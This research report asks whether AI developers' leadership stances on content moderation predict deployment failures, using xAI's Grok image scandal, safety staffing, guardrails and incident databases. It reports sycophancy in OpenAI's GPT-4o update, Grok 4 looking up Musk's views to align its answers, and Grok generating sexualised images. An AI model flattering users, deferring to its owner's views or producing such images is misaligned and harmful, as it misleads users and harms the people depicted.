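# Do Leadership Stances on Content Moderation Predict AI Deployment Failures?

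## What the question asks

Content moderation means deciding which user posts or AI outputs to allow, and removing, limiting or blocking the rest. Some technology executives have said publicly that companies moderate too much. Some of these executives also sell AI systems, a few of which have failed in public. The question is whether an outsider could use such statements, or other visible facts about a company, to predict which AI developers' products will cause harm.

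The question arises mainly from the case of Elon Musk. In April 2022, while bidding for the social network Twitter, he told the TED conference that he wanted the platform to be "very reluctant to delete things", as Vanian reported in *‘Let the tweet exist’* (2022). Musk bought the company that October and later renamed it X. Within about seven months of the purchase, he had cut its trust and safety staff (the people who write and enforce a company's rules against abuse of its products) by 30 percent. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Around New Year 2026, Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to a nonprofit's count cited by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The attorneys general of more than two dozen US states and territories joined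 the letter described in *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office. Lawsuits have continued, and Willis (2026) reported a new one on December 1 in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*.

Elon Musk opposed moderation, cut safety staff, and later presided over one of the most widely condemned chatbot failures, that of Grok. This suggests a connection, but it is one owner and one failure, and people went back to Musk's old statements because of what Grok did. People rarely search the past statements of executives whose chatbots haven't failed.

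### A version that could be false

One version of the hypothesis that evidence could contradict is that AI developers that show a given signal in one period have a higher harm rate in the next period than developers that don't show it.

Two of the terms in it need defining. A firm-level signal is a fact about a company that outsiders can see and that might forecast failures of its products. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could occur (conversations, say, or images generated). If $H$ is the count of harmful events for developer $i$ and $E$ is its exposure, then

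$$r_{i,t+1} = \frac{H_{i,t+1}}{E_{i,t+1}}$$

and the hypothesis is that the average of $r_{i,t+1}$ is higher among developers that showed the signal in period $t$ than among those that did not. If the two averages come out equal, or the wrong way round, the hypothesis is false for that signal.

Dividing by exposure matters a lot. In an invented example, a large developer's chatbot handles a billion conversations and causes 200 harmful events, while a small rival's handles 10 million and causes 20. Newspapers would mostly write about the large developer, which has ten times as many events but a tenth of the harm rate.

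There is no settled definition of a harmful event. The usual term is "incident", meaning an event in which a deployed AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions also include near misses, while others exclude them.

The two periods are meant to keep hindsight out of the analysis. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff, so anyone who measured its staffing in February 2026 would have recorded a company investing in safety. Records of the failure can also include evidence of the leader's attitude. The summary in OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, blames weakened safety measures that Musk reportedly encouraged. An analyst who used that entry as evidence of both the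 failure and the leader's attitude would find a relation between the two, but it wouldn't show whether one predicts the other.

A signal can also go wrong by giving a false alarm, where no failure follows the warning, or by missing a failure that comes without one. Both look possible here. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, among others, and if nearly every large company cuts safety staff, a cut does little to distinguish between them. A report carried by the broadcaster KEYT said researchers had found AI-generated videos of what appeared to be sexualised minors on TikTok and on OpenAI's Sora app, though neither company's leader is known for campaigning against moderation as Musk did.

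### What an outsider can see

The first signal is a cut in the staff who work on trust and safety, or on keeping a model's output within limits. Companies rarely volunteer the numbers. X had given estimates, but according to The Independent, the first specific public figures on where it made cuts came from its answers to Australia's online safety regulator. The figures cover the period up to May 31, 2023, and the size of the cut depends on which staff an analyst counts. Trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell by 30 percent, from 4,062 to 2,849. Engineers working on trust and safety fell by 80 percent, from 279 to 55. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* adds that the number of moderators employed directly by the company fell by more than half.

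Without a regulator, outsiders depend on leaks, employees' announcements and court papers. According to KEYT, the technology news site The Information reported in November 2025 that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. That report came weeks before the wave of images, so it counts as a warning. Other evidence came too late to serve as one. In February, Fortune (2026) used employees' public posts to piece together a run of departures from xAI, including that of Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led research and safety efforts. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported in June on a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns.

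A company can also be short of safety staff without cutting any. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The big documented cut happened at Twitter, before Grok existed. A signal defined strictly as a cut at the AI developer would therefore miss the size of the team, which may matter more. The team's size became public only after the failure, through former employees.

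Headcount is also a poor measure of quality. Fortune (2024) reported that X planned to bring more moderators in-house at a new centre in Austin, and several experts thought that in-house specialists could do better than the industry's usual arrangements. The same experts and insiders had reservations, but a smaller team organised differently might still do the job as well or better.

Public statements against moderation are much easier to observe, because they are dated and free to read. A leader's moderation stance is the view he or she expresses publicly on how much content a company should restrict, so nobody has to leak it. But it is hard to score. Musk has called himself a "free speech absolutist", according to Index on Censorship, which sounds like an extreme position. He also explained that by free speech he meant "that which matches the law", and Fortune (2022) reported that he wanted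 Twitter to block posts that are illegal in a given country, cryptocurrency scams and spam bots. Two careful readers could score that record quite differently. A fair test would need a scoring rule that somebody wrote down before looking at which products failed.

An answer would also need to separate what leaders say from what their companies do. Neumann and Overdorf (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, cite X and Meta as platforms that reduced enforcement in the name of free speech. In those cases the companies' actions matched the talk, but a leader can also complain about censorship without changing the moderation staff or rules, or dismiss the moderation team without saying anything publicly.

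The remaining signal, release cadence, is how often a developer ships new models or major features and how long it tests them first. Outsiders can learn release frequency from announcements, but testing time is mostly hidden, and news about it is patchy. In July 2025, for example, Platformer relayed a report from The Verge that OpenAI's GPT-5 would probably come out in August after additional testing and delays. Frequent releases do not prove short tests, because a company with several teams can test one model for months while it ships another. Anyone who uses release dates alone is assuming that frequent releases mean rushed testing, which is part of what a study of the hypothesis should find out.

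### Predicting without causing

The hypothesis is about prediction, and a signal can predict a failure without causing it. For example, a falling barometer warns of a storm because the change in air pressure that moves the needle also comes with bad weather, but pushing the needle back up doesn't stop the rain. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) uses this example to argue that observed probabilities are enough for forecasting, while anyone who plans to change the system must also know the direction of causation.

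A leader's speeches could easily predict AI deployment failures without causing them. An executive who cares about growth above everything else might speak against moderation to please users who resent it, and might separately approve short tests and loose limits on the model. The speeches would then predict failures quite well, but persuading the executive to keep quiet would prevent none of them. Staffing cuts are a more plausible cause, since somebody has to build and check the safeguards. Even so, a company that is short of money may cut safety staff along with everything else, and the other cuts may cause the harm.

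Whether the difference matters in practice depends on what someone wants to do with the signal. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is all the person needs. Economists call choices of this kind prediction policy problems, a term that *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) traces to work by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2015. A regulator who has few inspectors and must choose which developer to visit first is in roughly that position, although an inspection may prevent the failure, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the data. A regulator who wants to order a company to rehire its moderators needs to know much more, because the order helps only if the lack of moderators was causing the damage.

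### Moderating posts and limiting a model

An AI developer's main moderation problem is what its own model produces, whereas most of the public argument about moderation concerns what people post on social networks. Developers use guardrails, which are training, instructions and filters meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. *Legilimens* (2024) distinguishes training a model to reject unsafe requests from filtering, in which a separate check blocks unsafe requests or answers. Instructions, the text a developer gives the model before the user's request, are not fully dependable. Neumann and Overdorf point out that a written policy alone cannot completely control a model's behaviour.

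Moderating posts and limiting a chatbot differ in when they happen and who notices. Appel (2024) observes in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that platforms tend to act after a post is up, often because someone reported it, and that users can usually see a removal. A chatbot's limits mostly apply before the user receives anything, and the user may never learn that they were applied. *Llama Guard* (2023), which describes a filter that Meta built for AI conversations, also notes that model text differs from human posts in style and length and raises a broader range of potential harms, and that a filter has to judge a request and its answer as a pair.

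Skill at one of these jobs does not necessarily carry over to the other, and there is some direct evidence of this for software. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on real posts from the social network Bluesky, which they had labelled by hand. They scored each model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system catches most of the harmful posts and rarely flags harmless ones. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, a version of Llama Guard scored 0.14. The general-purpose model it was derived from scored 0.44, so specialising in AI safety had apparently made it worse at moderating people. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Only 2.7 percent of the posts, about 27, were harmful, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The experiment tested software rather than companies, but it is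 evidence against assuming that a safety tool works equally well wherever it is used.

X had the converse problem. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that its filters typically caught child sexual abuse material by matching images against a database of known ones, and that a picture an AI had just edited would not automatically trigger them. Safety staff at X also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Grok published its pictures as replies on X, so each was both a model's output and a social media post, and filters designed to recognise known images were a poor backup to the limits on the model. A developer could also run a permissive social network and a strict chatbot. For the hypothesis to hold, a leader's view of posts has to influence the limits on the model somehow, and shared technical skill does not seem a likely link.

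### The free-expression position

All of this can be true even if opposition to moderation is sincere. Moderators sometimes remove or label things they should have left alone. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine categories, and judged about 16 percent safe. People also disagree in good faith about where the limits belong, and a company that restricts much more than the law requires is making political choices for its users. People dispute whether Musk himself holds the position consistently. A Fortune (2022) article about his long history of silencing critics also quoted one person who called him "a true civil libertarian".

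The hypothesis is neutral on all of that because it concerns what happens to products, and a sincere leader and an insincere one could have equally harmful chatbots. A confirmed relation would not prove that more restriction is better either. The harm rate doesn't count the lawful and useful material that a cautious system blocks, which is one of the losses free-expression advocates care about most, so a chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly. Tighter control of a model also does not always achieve its aims. Appel recalls the outcry in 2024 when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, which brought accusations of bias against conservatives. Someone can accept that a leader's hostility to moderation predicts more harm and still think the freer product is worth having.

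## How a leader's view of moderation could affect a deployed model

An executive's opinion of moderation can affect a chatbot only by changing what employees write, train, switch on or approve. This could happen at several points, from the company's written rules to its reaction when the product causes harm. Some of these changes take effect much faster than others. Engineers can rewrite a model's standing instructions overnight, but changing how the model behaves without those instructions usually requires retraining it.

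### Written rules and training

Some developers publish a policy on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two kinds of rule in the company's policy, hard rules that users can't override and defaults that they can. The hard rules cover things like helping someone make a bomb. The defaults include one against abuse, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. A leader who wants less restriction could loosen the defaults and leave the hard rules alone, which might make the model ruder without making it more dangerous. OpenAI's stated position is fairly permissive. It says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary.

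Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its policy a constitution. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of *Claude's constitution*. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document in training to create artificial data and rank the model's responses, so an edit to it could eventually change the model.

Editing a model's written rules takes minutes, but the model's behaviour changes later. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind the text. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, but a broad group from several departments approves the final version, so a leader would have to persuade or overrule that group. A company can also fail to apply its rules. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, point out that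 X already banned nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated versions, when Grok's image scandal began.

A leader can also change a model's training data and what its graders reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses rewards. After showing a model examples of ideal responses, OpenAI has it write new ones, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model responds. An executive who finds a chatbot too preachy could ask for less weight on caution. A developer can also filter sexual material out of the training data or keep it. xAI reportedly trained Grok on some such material, according to Storyboard18's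 *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025).

Changes of this kind take weeks or months, and they can go further than intended. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, and the company's Model Spec discouraged it. A leader who asks for a slightly looser model could likewise get a much looser one, or one that has hardly changed.

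### Prompts and filters

Permissive language in a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, is poor evidence of weak guardrails. The English text of Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to help by default and not to decline requests that are "merely edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable." An opponent of moderation could have written those instructions, but a few lines later the text sets absolute rules against sexual content involving minors and tells Claude to stay extremely cautious for the rest of a conversation after refusing such a request.

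Editing the prompt is the quickest way to change a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement on child safety, and it largely fixed both problems by updating the system prompt. Someone could delete those instructions just as quickly, though any review the company requires before a prompt goes live could stop the change, and the model's training may limit its effect.

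Outsiders may not notice a change to a model's prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to the prompt don't reach businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface. xAI also publishes prompts, on the code-sharing site GitHub. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the prompt, but the software developer Simon Willison could not find that line in the published history.

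A leader's views can also affect a model more directly, without an employee acting on them. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, to align itself with the company. xAI itself gave this explanation, as Willison relayed, and added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

A leader can also decide which categories the filters cover and how readily they block requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the filters conservatively to launch safely and quickly, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. An executive who regards each wrongly blocked request as censorship would presumably choose a different setting, and engineers could apply it within hours.

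Tightening a model's safeguards takes longer than loosening them. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that effective safeguards are hard to build even for a company acting in good faith, because users find such inventive ways around them. The law limits how far a company can loosen safeguards, since child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, but it can also make them harder to improve. DiResta and Szóka note that strict American rules against possessing such material make it harder for developers to test whether their models will produce it.

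### Staff, release and response

The size of a safety team matters less if the team can't block a launch. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. At the time, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress. Afterwards, it committed to blocking launches over such problems even when the evidence was only qualitative.

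A leader can take away a team's veto in one meeting and lay off its members soon after, while rebuilding the team would probably take months. The main obstacles to making these cuts are inside the company, where the board may object or senior staff may threaten to leave.

Release decisions, including which features to leave out, take effect immediately. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 by limited invitation, with restrictions on all video uploads and on uploaded images of photorealistic people. These limits removed many opportunities for abuse before any filter had to work. A leader who wanted faster growth could have dropped the restrictions. Failed safety tests might block such a decision if the results are binding, and in principle app stores could too. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but DiResta and Szóka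 had seen no response from either company by the end of the month.

A leader's view of moderation may matter most once harm appears, because someone has to agree that there is a fault. OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-4o update on a Thursday, patched the system prompt late on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. After the Nazi pictures, Google switched off Gemini's image generation until it had a fix. xAI first restricted Grok's image generation to paying users and added guardrails two weeks after the controversy began, while Musk described calls to curb Grok as an effort to "suppress free speech". If a fault causes harm at a steady rate, one that lasts two weeks does nearly three times as much damage as one that lasts five days.

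Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, argue that denial after an incident delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need, which can prolong the harm. They classified reported responses but did not measure whether any of them worked, so the mechanism is plausible but they give no estimate of its size. Outside pressure can make a reluctant leader act. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators and public outrage with whatever concessions xAI made.

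### Following one photograph

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and asks a chatbot to show her in a transparent bikini. Whether the company's rules forbid this depends on how they are worded. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 Model Spec's category of prohibited content covers only sexual content involving minors, including alterations to material that a user supplies. Other rules, such as those on privacy and abuse, have to protect adults. OpenAI's usage policies do forbid sexual deepfakes of real people.

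The next question is whether the product accepts photographs of real people at all. If it does, the request meets a series of checks, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sets out for that company's image generator:

1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
2. A monitor examines the uploaded photograph together with the text. This can catch a harmless photograph with an abusive instruction, or an innocent-sounding instruction applied to the wrong photograph.
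3. The image model produces a picture, which may turn out harmless because of how the developer trained it.
4. The monitor inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

All four checks must fail for the user to get the image. They can fail even when the company's written policy forbids it. Public posting and a slow response aren't necessary for harm, but they make it worse. An image that only the user sees is already a violation, and posting it as a reply to the colleague also exposes it to her and everyone who reads the thread.

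If each check misses one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, one request in 10,000 gets through. But the checks all enforce the same rules. Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that the company has decided to allow, and $m$ the share of the rest that each check misses. Then the chance that a harmful request succeeds is

$$P = a + (1-a)\,m^4$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $a = 0$, this is 0.01 percent. If the company decides to allow 1 percent of harmful requests, it rises to about 1.01 percent, roughly a hundred times as much. Doubling every check's miss rate instead would raise it only to 0.16 percent. These numbers are invented, and real misses are not independent, since OpenAI uses the same monitor before and after generation. Still, the calculation shows how an executive could do more damage by changing the rules than by letting all the filters get somewhat worse.

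OpenAI's test results suggest that some kinds of output depend on the filters far more than others. The company wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and recorded what happened. For the larger of its two new models, the results in two categories were:

| Category | Harmless image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |

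Without the blocking, up to about 90 percent of the sexual prompts and about 12 percent of the hateful ones might have succeeded. Those are upper limits, because some blocked requests might have produced something harmless. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But a leader's decision to relax the filters would probably show up first in sexual images. The Next Web reported OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images a week, so even one harmful image in a million would mean more than 3,000 a week.

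### Other explanations for the same pattern

Suppose that developers whose leaders oppose moderation do turn out to have more failures. The leaders' views needn't be the reason.

Commercial pressure could cause both a leader's opposition to moderation and a model's failures, for example when an executive puts growth above everything else. When xAI charged for the image feature instead of removing it, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, saw a business model that put profits first. The GPT-4o episode also shows that a company can cause trouble by giving too much weight to what users like, even without campaigning against moderation.

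Product design is another possible explanation. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Musk's marketing of Grok as edgier than its rivals and the public visibility of its images amplified the problem with those images. Any developer that let strangers request edited photographs in public replies might have had a scandal. DiResta and Szóka also mention reports of extreme requests on Grok's own website, which suggests that the public replies were not the whole problem, although these reports described requests and did not count finished images. The leader's view may also have shaped the design, in which case the design is part of how that view affected the model, not a separate explanation. Comparing products that have the same features but different leaders would help distinguish the effect of design from that of the leader's view.

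Famous executives also attract reporters. Popchanovska and colleagues drew 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with a single media article representing each entry. If journalists watch one company more closely, such a collection will contain more of that company's failures, even if its harm rate is average.

Finally, a failure might influence a leader's stance, rather than the reverse. After a product embarrasses the company, an executive may start calling its critics censors, or may tighten the rules, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. Dates can sometimes show which came first. Musk made his 2022 remarks about Twitter before xAI existed, so Grok's failures can't have caused them. He defended Grok's images on free-speech grounds only after they appeared, so that defence can't be used to predict them.

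### Which failures a stance should predict

If a leader's stance on moderation itself matters, it should predict some kinds of failure better than others. Content moderation deals with material such as hate and sexual abuse, and has little to do with whether a chatbot gets a date wrong or cheats on a task by gaming the test. OpenAI's image tests cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm and several other categories, but not factual error. A leader who relaxed that whole system would barely change the accuracy of the model's answers.

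So a leader's opposition to moderation should go with a large increase in hateful or sexual output and a smaller one, or none, in factual errors and cheating. One way to measure this is to divide one ratio by another:

$$D = \frac{r^{\text{content}}_{1} / r^{\text{content}}_{0}}{r^{\text{other}}_{1} / r^{\text{other}}_{0}}$$

Here $r$ is a harm rate, "content" means hateful or sexual output, and "other" means factual errors and cheating. The subscript 1 marks developers whose leaders oppose moderation, and 0 marks the rest. Suppose the first group has 6 content failures and 30 other failures per million conversations, and the second has 2 and 20. The ratio is 3 for content failures and 1.5 for other failures, so $D$ is 2. General haste or carelessness should raise both kinds of failure, which would leave $D$ near 1.

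The measure also removes some of the distortion from press coverage. If journalists report the first group's failures twice as often, the ratios become 6 and 3, and $D$ is still 2. This works only if the extra attention applies equally to every type of failure. A reporter who knows that an executive dislikes moderation may look specifically for hateful output, so giving every model the same test questions would be better than counting news stories.

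A high $D$ would not rule out other explanations. Sexual content can be profitable, so commercial pressure could increase it without increasing factual errors, and so could public image replies. Hateful text is probably a better test, because it has less obvious commercial appeal and doesn't require an image feature.

A $D$ near 1 would also be ambiguous. A leader who dislikes moderation might cut the whole safety team, including the people who test for deception, and then every kind of failure would rise together. Or the company might keep some of that work. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) says it carefully measures its models' tendency towards deception and sycophancy, though measuring a tendency doesn't show that it is low. The choice of factual questions also matters, because an executive who distrusts moderators may also distrust established news sources and tell engineers to make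 the model do the same, which could produce errors about politics. Wrong arithmetic and invented citations would make a cleaner comparison.

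## How AI failures are counted

Counts of AI failures come mostly from public databases, and most entries in those databases began as news stories. Editors or software select the stories and label each with a company's name. Both steps affect comparisons of how much harm different developers' products cause.

### Three collections of incidents

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), an open collection that launched in 2020. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors seem to have read an article about an incident and passed it on. Human editors then review each submission.

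The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't try to establish whether each allegation is true. They normally leave out routine outages, failures that occur only in testing, and wrong answers that nobody relied on. If a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice, that counts as a near harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count, so the database has few records of safeguards like this working.

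Editors attach every article about an event to one numbered record, so fifty articles about the same crash count as one incident. A lawsuit over the crash a year later normally goes into the same record.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*. It too accepts submissions from the public, mainly news and trade press articles, which editors review. Its scope is wider, covering controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

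The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of human submitters. The software takes clusters of news articles from the service Event Registry, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or an unrelated event. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD publishes the AI-written reasoning behind each label. For example, one story about AI's potential use in espionage and cyberattacks was classified as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. The software works in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may become a separate entry.

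In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Both have grown since. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new AIID records between May and July, with the numbering reaching 1618. The AIID probably holds slightly fewer records than that, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. By November, the OECD site listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

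The best combined count, 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026, comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper merged all three collections to compare incidents with companies' securities filings. It removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed to it, then grouped records of the same event. Of the remaining incidents, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. An analyst who used only the two human-edited collections would therefore miss about two thirds of the incidents.

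### What a raw count measures

The most often quoted yearly figures come from the AIID by way of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, add 149 for 2023 from the previous year's edition. These numbers can still change because editors keep adding incidents to past years.

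Williams and Scurrell read the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the counts would also rise if people simply used AI more, or if contributors caught a larger share of the failures. For company $i$ in a given period,

$$N_i = p_i \times E_i \times r_i$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is exposure and $r$ is the harm rate. The remaining term, $p$, is the reporting propensity, meaning the chance that someone notices a harmful event, publishes it and enters it in a database. The equation is true by definition if each record covers exactly one event.

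Reporting propensity can vary a lot because a failure has to pass several stages before it enters a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If one company's failures had a 60 percent chance of passing each stage and another's had a 50 percent chance, about 4.7 percent of the first company's failures would enter the database, compared with about 1.6 percent of the second's. The first company would have about three times as many records for the same number of failures.

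Here is a second invented example, with two companies of very different sizes:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 800 million | 30 million |
| Share of harmful events recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Estimated harmful events | 400 | 50 |
| Harmful events per million users | 0.5 | 1.67 |

A has four times as many records as B, but B's harm rate is about 3.3 times as high.

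Outsiders can often find at least rough figures for the first two rows, but not for the third, because nobody has a list of the failures that went unrecorded. If two thirds of B's harmful events had reached the database instead of a fifth, the same number of records would mean only 15 harmful events and a harm rate of 0.5 per million, the same as A's. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, because one person may ask a chatbot one question a month while another talks to it for hours every day.

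Dividing by exposure also doesn't correct for the extra press attention that famous executives attract. This attention is the biggest problem for the hypothesis about leaders when it depends on a leader's public stance, as when journalists watch a company more closely because its owner complains about censorship.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to get more out of poor data, which is to estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. The analyst begins with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For harm, and then again for exposure, the analyst uses the best of four tiers of evidence:

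1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official vehicle crash filings.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

News-based databases play a small part in estimating harm. They set a minimum, since the true number can't be lower than the number already on record. The harm rate rises when harm grows faster than exposure. When exposure is growing, the trend is called "escalating" if the harm rate is rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. Two other labels cover cases where exposure shrinks.

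Mengesha and colleagues' main case study concerns conversations in which people in the US turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. There is no public count of such conversations, so the estimate is second-tier. It starts from ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They kept the roughly 18 percent in the US, then scaled up to cover rival chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published how often its models responded badly to such conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues converted into a failure rate of about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August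 and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm went up while the harm rate fell by almost half, so the trend counts as mitigating. This result is not very secure. A simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5 gave a 58.6 percent chance that the trend was mitigating, a 9.8 percent chance that it was escalating, and a 31.6 percent chance that the data were inconclusive.

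This study's estimate of the level of harm is less reliable than the trend it shows. OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations it described as challenging, so applying them to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the number of bad responses. The trend would reverse only if the measured drop in failure rates from 60 to 8 percent were badly wrong.

The case study can't show which company's chatbot is safer because it applies ChatGPT's figures to all of them. This assumes that every developer has the same harm rate, which a test of the hypothesis would need to check. There was little choice, because as of May 2026 there were no public figures on how many users of Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot, had such conversations.

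Comparing companies also loses the method's main advantage. If a database misses 95 percent of cases every year, the omission doesn't affect the trend from one year to the next. But two companies can have very different shares of missing cases in the same year, which distorts the comparison between them. An analyst could regain some of the advantage by comparing each company with its own past, provided that press interest in the company hadn't changed. Press interest would have changed for a company whose owner had just become famous for opposing moderation.

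Some of the failures most relevant to moderation are especially hard to measure from incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify deepfake scams but could not, partly because scammers don't disclose how many people they target. For sexual deepfakes, they recommend using surveys and platform data instead of incident reports. Yearly totals can also hide a short burst of harm. Comparing 2025 with 2026, for example, would split Grok's wave of sexualised images between the two years and would not show how quickly it happened.

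### Usage is growing faster than incidents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison for the most capable general-purpose AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and an insurer would like an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The paper uses an index of incidents and an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: AIID records, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on things like banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending.

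From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by roughly 100 percent a year and the usage index by roughly 350 percent, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by just over 80 percent. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each possible combination of one or two data series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own figures, and those are mostly missing for 2023.

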